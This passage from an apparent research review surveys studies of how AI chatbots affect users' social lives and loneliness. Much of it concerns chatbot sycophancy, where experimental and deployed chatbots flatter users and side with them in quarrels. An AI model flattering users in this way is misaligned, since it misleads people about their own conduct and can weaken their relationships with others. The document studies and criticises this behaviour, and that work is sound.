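The third study tested whether a chatbot's flattery affects how people think about their friends. Its 592 participants each named someone they would normally ask for advice, discussed the problem with a chatbot, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. After a flattering chat, they expected to need slightly more effort to make the person understand (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.27). The second result suggests that chatbots could displace conversations with friends,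 because people who feel they have talked enough have less reason to contact someone else. However, the study did not record whether participants contacted the person they had named.

The fourth study is the most relevant to lasting effects. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that questioned their reasoning, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about topics such as relationships, careers and personal habits. Unlike many companion chatbots, these kept no memory from one conversation to the next.

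People in the flattering group were less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those in the neutral group, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale (d = 0.26), but they didn't spend less time with others (d = −0.05). Participants generally still preferred to ask friends and family for advice rather than the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller in the flattering group than in the neutral one. The difference was no larger among people with weak social networks, although Perry and others worry most about isolated people.

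Both groups were fairly satisfied with their social lives and differed by only a fifth of a point. Ibrahim and colleagues had also listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure rather than a main one. The result therefore needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

They think this happened because flattery raised the standard by which participants judged people. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the flattering group. In a mediation analysis, the narrowing of this gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The flattered participants did not feel significantly less understood by people, so the gap seems to have narrowed mainly because they felt more understood by the chatbot. Something else that flattery changed could account for part of that 41%.

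The article doesn't show whether three weeks with the flattering chatbot made people less satisfied with their friends or the neutral chatbot made people more satisfied. A comparison with the group that had no chatbot might have shown this, but the article doesn't make one for social satisfaction. That group took only the first and last surveys, and the researchers tracked social satisfaction in the surveys between them. The article does compare the groups on well-being, where using any chatbot had a small positive effect that the researchers call suggestive.

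### What the comparison chatbot changes

Ibrahim and colleagues considered a simpler reason for the lower satisfaction. If a chatbot keeps telling a man that he is right about his brother, he may come to think worse of his brother. In an additional experiment, 1,099 people each had one conversation with either the flattering or the neutral chatbot about a conflict with another person. The flattered participants did not blame the other person more than the neutral group did, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

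This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, who found that one flattering conversation made people more certain they were right and less willing to make amends. The two teams measured different things, which explains part of the difference. Ruth could decide that she was entitled to stay in bed on Saturday without blaming Tom for being angry. She would then score higher on believing she was right but no higher on blame.

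The choice of comparison probably matters more. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that told users they had been wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one meant to be impartial and offer several perspectives. They had GPT-4o answer without any instruction to agree or disagree, then used a second pass to remove any remaining validating language.

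After the conversation in the live experiment, flattered participants rated themselves at about 5.2 out of 7 for being in the right, and criticised participants at about 4.2. The experiment can't show how much of this difference came from flattery and how much from criticism, because participants gave ratings only after the chat and there was no comparison group who had discussed the quarrel with nobody. If such a group would have averaged 5.2, the whole difference came from criticism making people doubt themselves, and if it would have averaged 4.2, the whole difference came from flattery. Most people probably go into a quarrel believing they are mostly right, so it would be surprising if criticism contributed nothing.

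Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a neutral baseline, explaining that when they tried neutral replies, people often read them as approval. This is plausible, since a friend who responds to a confession only by asking what happened next seems to approve. If users took the impartial chatbot's neutrality as approval too, the comparison in the additional experiment would understate the effect of flattery. The second pass that removed validating language may have reduced this problem, but people could still read approval into a reply that contained none.

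The comparison between the flattering and critical chatbots shows how much a developer could change users' views of a quarrel by making a chatbot side with or against them. It also has some relevance to chatbots already in use, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users about as often as the flattering chatbot did when the researchers gave them the same conversations to continue. The comparison with a neutral chatbot isolates the effect of active approval. Neither comparison shows whether someone would do better to ask a chatbot or to keep the quarrel to themselves, and neither includes advice from a real friend.

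Conlon and Schwardmann studied decisions rather than quarrels, and included a group without a chatbot for comparison. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and contributing to a common pool. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to an ordinary chatbot or a more flattering one.

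The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Despite this one-sided advice, it brought the choices of people who leaned opposite ways closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with deciding alone. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push those choices further apart. The more flattering chatbot brought choices together less, but it did not push them significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

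Conlon and Schwardmann think this happened because the chatbot also gave people information they hadn't considered, and because many people allowed for its bias. A flattering chatbot can be better than no adviser if it supplies some new facts. The effect was similar in moral and non-moral tasks, which is encouraging for decisions about generosity.

It may not extend to quarrels. Someone deciding how much to give a stranger has little pride at stake, and the chatbot can explain how the task works. In a quarrel like Ruth's, the chatbot has only the user's account, so it can add few facts, and it flatters the user's own conduct. An experiment would show how much of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found is due to flattery if it compared people who discussed quarrels with a flattering, neutral or critical chatbot and people who discussed them without one.

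### Honesty, humility and making amends

Of the virtues, these experiments bear most closely on honesty with oneself, which includes seeing one's own faults, through participants' ratings of whether they were in the right. To test this properly, researchers need to study participants' own quarrels and know who was at fault. In the imagined quarrels, it was fairly clear who was at fault, but participants were judging a character they were playing. The live conversations were about participants' own conduct, but no independent judge had decided whether they had behaved badly. Together, the experiments make it likely that a chatbot's verdict can distort how people see themselves, but neither kind shows that people became worse at facing the truth in general.

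Willingness to make amends relates to responsibility and the mutual regard that a friendship needs. Cheng and colleagues measured it by asking participants whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves to stop the problem happening again. The last question is the most interesting for character because it concerns more than a single quarrel, but the researchers averaged the three answers. A higher score also isn't always better. A woman who apologises whenever her husband shouts would score highly, and a chatbot that told her she had done nothing wrong might be helping her.

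These experiments recorded whether participants intended to make amends minutes after a conversation, but nobody followed up to find out whether they had contacted the other person. Many people who intend to apologise never do, and Ruth meant to tell Tom the truth for two days before she rang him. Cheng told Stanford University that she worries people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations. That loss would be moral deskilling, and researchers can't detect it from intentions recorded so soon after a conversation.

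Ibrahim and colleagues more directly measured intellectual humility, which means recognising that one's opinions might be wrong. After three weeks, the flattering and neutral groups hardly differed on it (d = 0.01). Flattered participants also did not rate themselves significantly more favourably than the average person. They were slightly more inclined to rate themselves above people they knew (d = 0.14), but this could easily be due to chance.

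The result on humility is the best evidence so far against the idea that a few weeks of flattery make people arrogant, but it is less reassuring than it looks. People tend to become more open to being wrong when a friend or partner makes them feel understood, perhaps because they have less need to defend themselves. The flattering chatbot's users felt increasingly understood, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that they didn't get the same benefit. They also found that the chatbot's advice was less considerate of others and more focused on the user than the other chatbots' advice, and that its users intended more strongly to follow it. Users who followed it may have treated people worse without becoming less humble in general.

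The remaining measures concern feelings about people and expectations of them. Expecting a conversation with a friend to take effort isn't a vice, and someone who expects it and rings anyway may be showing patience. Lower satisfaction doesn't make a person unkind either. A man who finds his wife a little less understanding than ChatGPT can still treat her as he did before, though he may stop trying if he stays disappointed for years. None of these experiments measured patience, for example by timing how long participants would listen to a friend complain.

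### Why people prefer to be flattered

Participants liked the flattering chatbots, which gives companies a reason to keep making them. After the live conversations about quarrels, people rated the flattering chatbot's answers 0.46 points higher than the critical one's on a 7-point scale. They also trusted it more and rated themselves 0.61 points more likely to ask it similar questions again. This isn't surprising, because the critical chatbot condemned whatever they had done.

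In the last of the five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 participants discussed a personal situation with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot in random order, without knowing which was which, and then chose one to continue with. The flattering chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of participants, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often valued its objectivity.

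People can recognise that a flattering chatbot isn't a better adviser and still prefer its company. As Perry told Scientific American, subtle flattery "makes us feel good". Frankness can also seem rude. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective chatbot as less respectful than both an ordinary one and the most flattering one (3.66 against 4.47 for the most flattering). Yet they exchanged about as many messages with it as with the others. People may put up with a blunt chatbot for one discussion but choose a different one for the next.

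People seem to want only a limited amount of flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found that users considered their extra-flattering chatbot less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there were signs that they were less keen to use it again. In these experiments, people preferred some flattery to none and an ordinary amount to a lot. That would fit a market in which companies keep chatbots about as flattering as they are now, rather than making them steadily more so. However, the comparison involved decisions about money and policy, and someone whose partner has just left them may want more praise than someone choosing investments.

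Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users pick a chatbot's style won't solve the problem, because a majority will pick the flattering one. Their participants exchanged only a few messages with each version and had no reason to think about the effects on their friendships. Even so, after trying all three, 45% chose the neutral or the challenging chatbot, a large minority that could interest a company wanting to offer a franker companion.

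## Trials that give people a chatbot, or take it away, for weeks

The experiments on flattery mainly compared one chatbot with another, so they can't show whether people would get on better with each other if they used no chatbot. Several teams have tried to find out by giving people a chatbot for a few weeks, and one team paid regular users to stop. These trials measured how lonely people felt and how much they socialised, but none measured whether participants became less patient or less honest with their friends. The results are therefore better evidence about whether chatbots replace human company than about whether they change users' character.

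A conversation with a companion seems to relieve loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026) found that 15 minutes with a chatbot lowered loneliness by about 7 points out of 100. Fifteen minutes with another person lowered it about as much, while YouTube videos made no significant difference. In their week-long trial, 314 people talked to a chatbot every day and felt less lonely after the daily session than before it (d = 0.20). But loneliness also fell over the week among 362 people who only filled in a daily survey, so any gradual improvement may not have come from the chatbot.

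### Replika or word games

The trial by Guingrich and Graziano most closely resembles downloading a companion app out of curiosity. They randomly assigned 183 adults either to text with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof. The 155 who finished did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week, so the trial was a fair test of light daily use.

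After three weeks, the Replika users and the word-game players did not differ significantly in loneliness. They also scored about the same on an 18-question scale of social health, with questions such as whether people feel they belong in their community and how they feel about the things they do with others. The Replika users were no more likely to report that their daily task had affected their relationships.

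This makes a large average effect unlikely, but a small one could easily have gone undetected. A trial with about 78 people in each group will usually detect a difference of 0.45 standard deviations but will often miss smaller ones. Most effects in the flattery experiments were smaller than 0.45 standard deviations.

One difference did appear after a week. Replika users agreed more with statements such as "I want or need someone to talk to right now", averaging 1.95 on a 5-point scale against 1.46 for the word-game players. The gap remained after two weeks but had disappeared by the end of the third. It might be a good sign if talking to Replika made people want more conversation and they rang a friend. It might also mean that Replika left them unsatisfied. The statements didn't specify human company, so some participants may have wanted to go back to the app.

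Guingrich and Graziano write in their summary that the link between anthropomorphism and social impact "may be cause for concern". Whether it is depends on how they measured impact. They asked participants how harmful or helpful Replika had been to their social interactions, and then to their relationships with family and friends, on scales where 4 was neutral. For each answer they took the distance from neutral and ignored the direction:

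impact = average of |answer − 4|

Suppose a man answers 6 to both questions because Replika gave him the courage to ring his brother, and a woman answers 2 to both because she has been ignoring her sister. Both get an impact score of 2. The correlation between this score and anthropomorphism was 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, but it would look the same whether Replika was helping people or harming them.

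Guingrich and Graziano also ran the analysis with the direction of the effects included. People who anthropomorphised Replika more were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships, and the correlation rose from 0.61 after one week to 0.71 after three. The data therefore give no sign that seeing Replika as humanlike went with harm. The worry that anthropomorphism makes harm worse makes sense only as a prediction about other companions. If anthropomorphism strengthens whatever effect a companion has, a bad companion will do more damage to people who see it as human.

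The reports of benefit also deserve some doubt. People who anthropomorphised Replika more did not score significantly higher on the separate scale of social health, where an improvement in their relationships should have appeared. Among the word-game players, those who attributed more of a mind to the games reported more impact on their social lives (a correlation of 0.33). Wordle is unlikely to have changed players' relationships with their parents, so some people probably give higher ratings to whatever a researcher asks about.

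### A chatbot or a classmate

Comparing a companion with word games shows the effect of replacing one solitary pastime with another. A companion might do more harm if it replaces a person. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, tested this with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

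Loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted each other and by around 2% among those who texted the chatbot Sam or kept a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Sam improved students' mood compared with journaling. This relief did not build up over the two weeks, much as in the week-long trial by De Freitas and colleagues.

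*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of the messages in which the chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But the students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li thinks this may explain why Sam did less to reduce loneliness, and told UBC that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". This resembles Lott and Hasselberger's objection that a companion doesn't need anyone's care, but Li's version is a hypothesis about what makes people less lonely. Researchers could test it by pairing students with human partners and varying how often the partners had troubles of their own to discuss.

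There are more ordinary explanations. A fellow student can save you a seat in a lecture or invite you to a party, and a third of the students who texted another person swapped contact details at the end. The pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before texting, which nobody could do with Sam. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC that companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly.

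On displacement, the trial suggests that what students lose by spending an evening with a chatbot depends on what they would otherwise have done. They lose nothing if they would have written in a diary, but they lose the beginnings of a friendship if they would have texted a classmate. They probably won't notice that loss, because Sam, the chatbot, was kinder than the classmate would have been.

### Different chatbots, similar social lives

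Two larger trials gave everyone a chatbot and varied what it was like. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. The researchers asked some to talk about personal matters and others about impersonal ones, and let a third group talk about whatever they liked.

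In the latest version of their article, Fang and colleagues report that none of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. An earlier version did report effects, and 404 Media quotes its statement that some chatbot use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness". Claims that voice chatbots reduce loneliness, or do so only when used in moderation, probably refer to that version.

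Participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic but let participants decide how much to use the chatbot, so on this point the trial is no better evidence than a survey that follows people for a month. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may talk to the chatbot more and see his friends less, and the breakup would explain both. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to use a chatbot for an hour a day and others for five minutes.

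The other large trial varied how hard the chatbot tried to befriend people. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* surveyed the 2,028 participants, all British adults, about their habits just before the trial began. Over four weeks, they talked for five to ten minutes every weekday with a version of Llama, an open language model from Meta. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues randomly assigned some of them to discuss emotional and personal topics and others to discuss British policy debates.

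Instead of telling the chatbot to be friendly, the researchers altered its internal workings. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained another list, called a steering vector, that pushes those numbers towards the pattern the model has when it behaves like someone seeking a relationship. They then added the vector at one of five strengths:

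new internal state = old internal state + λ × steering vector

At λ = +1, the chatbot joked, professed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user. At λ = −1, it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as Llama normally does. This method gives finer control than written instructions, and participants can't override it through conversation. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 behaved as if λ were about 0.28.

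Which version people used made almost no difference to their social lives after a month. Kirk and colleagues combined questions about loneliness and about contact with friends and family into a single score for social health. Participants with the friendlier versions scored 0.04 standard deviations higher than those with the colder ones (margin of error −0.02 to 0.10). Unlike the Replika trial, this one was large enough to detect small effects, so it is good evidence that a month of brief chats with a friendlier chatbot is not worse for people's social lives than with a colder one. It can't show whether either is worse than using no chatbot.

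A chatbot's warmth may also matter less than its flattery, which did seem to lower users' social satisfaction in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. But the measures differ, and a chatbot can be affectionate and still disagree with its user.

Kirk and colleagues did find a change in how people felt about the chatbot, the most worrying result in the trial. In the first session, participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, participants became sadder each week about conversations ending, and their sadness grew faster with the friendlier versions. Participants also felt less and less understood. By the end, people who'd had a friendlier version were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

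About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while enjoying it less, a pattern the researchers compare to the early stages of a dependency. Roughly one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. The moderately friendly version (λ = 0.5) had the strongest effects, because the most effusive one put people off.

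Besides using questionnaires, the researchers let participants choose at the end of the study whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. People who had talked to it for a month were twice as likely to do so as a separate group of 1,506 people who had had only one conversation, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups.

Somebody who wants a companion more than they did a month ago may eventually spend evenings with it that they used to spend with friends. A trial that limits chatbot use to ten minutes a day can't show whether that happens. The sadness may also overstate the attachment, since people are often sorry to lose things they soon forget, and much of the increase came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access.

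### An experiment without a chatbot

Some headlines about companions and social isolation rest on much weaker evidence than weeks-long trials. Petrova (2026), in *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties*, describes research by Gupta, Saxena and Kataria in *Psychology & Marketing*. In the main experiment, the researchers asked 167 students to imagine feeling lonely and turning to a digital friend. Half then read about a chatbot that responded with deep empathy, and half about one that gave generic replies. Those who read about the empathic chatbot expected to feel better but less connected to other people, and feeling close to the chatbot seemed to explain both expectations.

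The experiment measured what these students thought would happen to them. They didn't talk to a chatbot as part of it, and nobody checked on their friendships afterwards. In a follow-up with 350 students, some imagined the chatbot sitting beside them through augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the real world. This group expected larger effects of both kinds. The researchers had started from posts by Replika users, a few of whom wrote that they no longer had time for their friends. The experiments suggest that students find such stories believable.

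People are not very good at this sort of prediction. De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how lonely they would feel after 15 minutes with a chatbot. The average forecast was about 44 out of 100, but the average rating afterwards was 34. If people misjudge 15 minutes by that much, their forecasts about months of friendship are weak evidence. In *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, a later article on the same research, Petrova (2026) is more cautious than the title suggests and tells readers not to assume that such chatbots will inevitably ruin relationships.

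### Two weeks without AI

All the trials so far gave a chatbot to people who might never have chosen one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead took AI away from people who already used it. They recruited 625 Americans who had had a ChatGPT account for at least a month and used it for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned them to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day.

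A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. The researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, which would catch anyone who switched to a phone. Everyone had signed up to give up AI, and the comparison group did so for a single day so that the two groups would be more alike in what they expected from the study and in their willingness to stay in it.

The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations. Some figures come from the main surveys and others from short daily ones.

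| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without AI (β) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Social interactions each day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Social satisfaction | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |

These effects are small. If the groups had started out equal and someone picked one person at random from each, the person without AI would be less lonely about 53% of the time and would have more in-person interactions about 55% of the time.

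Both this trial and the flattery trial measured social satisfaction. In this trial, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance. It missed by more after a correction for testing many outcomes, which is needed because a few will look impressive by luck. People were a little happier with their human company when they had no AI in this trial, or a less flattering one in the flattery trial, but neither result is firm.

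In the daily surveys, the gap between the groups in how many people they dealt with widened over the two weeks, as did the gap in time spent socialising. Both gaps should have narrowed if participants had only made an extra effort to see people in the first few days. Participants also didn't work significantly less, so the extra socialising doesn't seem to have taken time away from their jobs.

### Asking people instead

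For 84.4% of these people, the most frequent use of ChatGPT was productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. A fifth said they had never used AI for social purposes. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested what happens when people lose a tool they use mainly for work and everyday questions, rather than an AI companion. It is surprising that this affected their social lives.

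The researchers think AI had been replacing small requests for help to other people. During the two weeks, some participants asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. Someone can find out how long to roast a chicken faster from ChatGPT than from their mother, but if they ring her, they will also hear her news, and she will know they thought of her.

Calls like that are also practice. Asking a favour means choosing a moment when the other person isn't busy, putting up with a long answer and owing them something afterwards. If AI removes many such occasions, moral deskilling might happen even without an AI companion. This is a guess about what the meetings were like, because Zhao and colleagues measured how often people met and how lonely they felt.

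Participants' own explanations only partly support the researchers' account. When asked how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% of the 14-day group described an improvement and 42.3% described little or no change. Only 7.7% mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI, while 9.2% credited more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices. The device-time explanation isn't specific to AI, and Zhao and colleagues note that people who give up social media also tend to do more offline. A comparison group who gave up some other website for two weeks would help to separate this explanation from the researchers' own.

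The researchers' exploratory mediation analysis suggested that time spent socialising accounted for part of the fall in loneliness, and satisfaction with that socialising for a larger part.

Two weeks after the experiment ended, 442 participants answered another survey. Those who had gone without AI for 14 days were still less lonely than the others, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also reported using AI less, but among the 326 who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. Perhaps some of the habits people had formed without AI, such as calling their mothers, lasted after they could use ChatGPT again.

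Pride in completing the two weeks could have influenced the 14-day group's answers about loneliness. At the follow-up, the group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, which they had not at the end of the two weeks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such effects take time to develop. But the group had also recently finished something difficult and earned an $80 bonus for it, whereas the comparison group had earned $5.71.

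Uneven dropout is another reason for caution. By the end of the experiment, 14% of the 14-day group had left, compared with 26% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were busy and sociable, those who stayed would be lonelier than the group as a whole. The researchers adjusted for dropout in two ways and got similar results, though no adjustment can fully account for people who stopped answering. Some participants also used AI when they were supposed to abstain, which would tend to make the measured effect smaller than the real one. Among those who reached the end, about 81% of the 14-day group had stayed off AI throughout, compared with 92% of the one-day group.

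### Why removal might show more than addition

Giving people a chatbot for weeks had little effect on their social lives, but taking one away had some effect, so the trials' results appear to conflict.

| Trial | What the researchers compared | Use of AI | Social result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | At least 10 minutes a day for 3 weeks | No significant difference |
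| Li | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | Daily texting for 2 weeks | Chatbot no better than a journal for loneliness |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and topic | Daily conversations for 4 weeks | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer or colder chatbots | 5–10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | No significant difference |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or 1 day without AI | At least 15 minutes a day before the trial | Less loneliness, more contact in person |

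The trials may not disagree. Fang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues gave everyone a chatbot, so their trials can't show whether having one at all makes a difference. The trials by Guingrich and Graziano and by Li had groups without a chatbot, but were much smaller. Giving up AI made people less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations. If Replika had made people lonelier by the same amount, a trial with 155 people would have failed to detect the effect about nine times in ten. AI could be having the same small effect on new and long-standing users, with only one trial so far large enough to detect it.

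If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that new users have not yet rearranged their lives around AI. Someone who started using Replika a few days ago still calls the same friends, while someone who has used ChatGPT for three years may have stopped asking colleagues for help so long ago that the colleagues no longer expect it. Zhao and colleagues found some support for this, since loneliness fell more among people with older accounts. Taken at face value, their figures imply a fall of about 0.2 standard deviations for someone whose account was one standard deviation older than average, and almost none for someone whose account was one standard deviation newer. The trials that gave people chatbots also found near-zero effects in new users.

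However, people chose when to open their accounts. Those who signed up in ChatGPT's first months may have been keener on technology or had jobs that kept them at a screen, and either could explain why a break helped them more. To rule this out, a trial would have to follow new users for a year or two, but Zhao and colleagues point out that people who have never used AI are becoming hard to find.

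The trials also differed in how much chatbot use they added or removed. Those that assigned a chatbot mostly asked for short daily sessions, while Zhao and colleagues recruited people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and blocked nearly every assistant they might have used instead. Yet within that trial, people who had spent more time on AI each day did not benefit more from giving it up. This does not fit well with a simple account in which every extra hour with a chatbot does a bit more damage. It is also hard to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' finding that heavy users fared worse, unless loneliness drove their use rather than resulting from it.

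What the AI replaces may matter more than how long people spend on it. A ten-second question about a recipe may replace a phone call, while someone may draft a report with AI for an hour without replacing any contact with other people. Researchers paid participants in the Replika trial to add ten minutes of chat to their day. That time could come from television or scrolling on a phone, and participants could still ask a neighbour about the boiler. People who give up ChatGPT lose its answers to dozens of small questions, some of which they then have to ask each other.

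Even then, the effect of removing AI wouldn't measure the harm it had done, because people who lose AI for a few weeks may behave differently from people who never had it. People who gave it up permanently would find other ways to get answers, such as an ordinary search engine, and their extra conversations with other people might dwindle. The gap in social contact was still growing after two weeks, but that is too short a time to tell whether it would last.

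Participants' expectations could also have produced part of the contrast, because people who give up ChatGPT know they have done so. Many people believe that less technology means more real life, and that belief, along with a daily survey asking how many people they have seen, may prompt someone who has just given up AI to arrange to meet a friend. Expectations have less effect when a study gives people a chatbot, because hardly anyone who agrees to try Replika sets out to see less of their friends. The comparison group's single day off reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since those participants knew from the second day that they were back to normal.

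Companion users might respond quite differently from the people in this trial. The trial excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out many of the people most attached to a chatbot. Someone who relies on Replika for company may also have nobody to turn to when it disappears, whereas people who rely on ChatGPT for spreadsheets can ask their colleagues.

Researchers could learn more by recruiting people who use AI for both company and work, then blocking only the companionship for some and only the work for others. This is easy when people use separate apps, such as Replika on their phone and ChatGPT at the office. But most people who use AI socially do both in the same ChatGPT window, so researchers would need software to detect when a question about a tense email had turned into a conversation about the colleague. Until someone runs such a trial, it is an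 open question whether a widower who loses his evening chats with Replika would go back to his club or watch television instead.

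## Studies that follow existing users over months

Most people in the trials used a chatbot because researchers asked them to, and only for a few weeks. Three other studies tracked people's voluntary use over a year or more. These studies can detect changes too slow for a trial, such as a widower gradually giving up his club. But nobody assigned the chatbots at random, so each study needs another way to tell whether a companion changed someone's social life or a poor social life led them to a companion.

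### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people, with an average age of 40, answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used a chatbot socially in the past four months, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company. Dunn was also the senior author of Li's trial with students.

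One of Folk and Dunn's two measures of loneliness was a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt from others over the same four months. People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots in the next, four months later. People who used chatbots more in one survey also tended to feel more isolated in the next. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size.

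The other measure, a broader one of social connection, gave a different result. Feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but more use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which a technology is unlikely to change within months. A single question about isolation may also reflect passing moods.

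Neither measure records how much time people spent with others. Folk and Dunn suspect that easy conversations with AI replace more rewarding ones with people, but someone can feel isolated even while spending a lot of time with others.

### Telling the two directions apart

Researchers call a study that repeatedly asks the same people the same questions a panel study. Unlike a single survey, it shows what came first. In the simplest model, two equations predict each person's next answers from their present ones:

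isolation next time = a × isolation now + b × chatbot use now

chatbot use next time = c × chatbot use now + d × isolation now

The terms with a and c account for the tendency of lonely people to stay lonely and heavy users to stay heavy users. If b is above zero, people who use chatbots more are later more isolated than their present isolation would predict. d can be above zero at the same time, in which case isolated people later use chatbots more than their present use would predict.

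This simple model can show an effect where there is none. Suppose Priya usually rates her isolation at 5 out of 7 and talks to a chatbot most evenings. She fills in the spring survey after a good week and answers 4, and by summer she is back to 5. The model predicts about 4 for summer, so the rise counts as an effect of her heavy use, though nothing in her life has changed. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year*, which applies these methods to students' phone habits, explains that the simple model mixes differences between people with changes in one person. The two can go in opposite directions.

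A more careful model estimates each person's usual levels of chatbot use and isolation and analyses only departures from them. Researchers can use it to test whether Priya is more isolated than usual after using the chatbot more than usual. According to *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models*, this adjusts for anything about her that stays the same and has a constant influence, such as shyness, even if nobody measured it. The method needs at least three surveys, and Folk and Dunn had four. They describe their findings in terms of increases in use and loneliness, the kind of change this model is meant to examine.

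*Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* points out that even the careful model can't rule out a cause that changes over time. If Priya became depressed over the winter, she might first stay up late talking to the chatbot and only later stop answering her friends' messages. Her chatbot use would rise before her isolation without causing it.

Folk and Dunn asked about some events that could explain the link between chatbot use and social connection, including breakups, house moves and becoming a parent. People tended to feel less connected four months after a breakup, but they didn't use chatbots more, so breakups probably don't explain the link. Questions about events would miss a slowly worsening depression. Folk cautioned 404 Media against calling the pattern a "spiral", because other things could have been changing in people's lives. He and Dunn call their analyses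 exploratory.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a shorter study, surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were less lonely in the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social situations, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The researchers also tried the more careful model, but it did not converge on an answer, so their results come from a version of the simpler model and may partly reflect stable differences between students.

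### A year on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a companion app where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and personas that they or others have invented. All had used it for more than a month, and about half for more than a year. The researchers went back about 12 months later and reached 439 of them. An earlier survey of Character.AI users from the same laboratory, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), had covered only one point in time.

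The researchers measured three aspects of use. Intensity combined time spent on the app with answers to questions such as whether the app had become part of the person's routine and whether they would be sorry to lose it. Companionship meant using the characters for company, and self-disclosure meant feeling able to tell them personal things.

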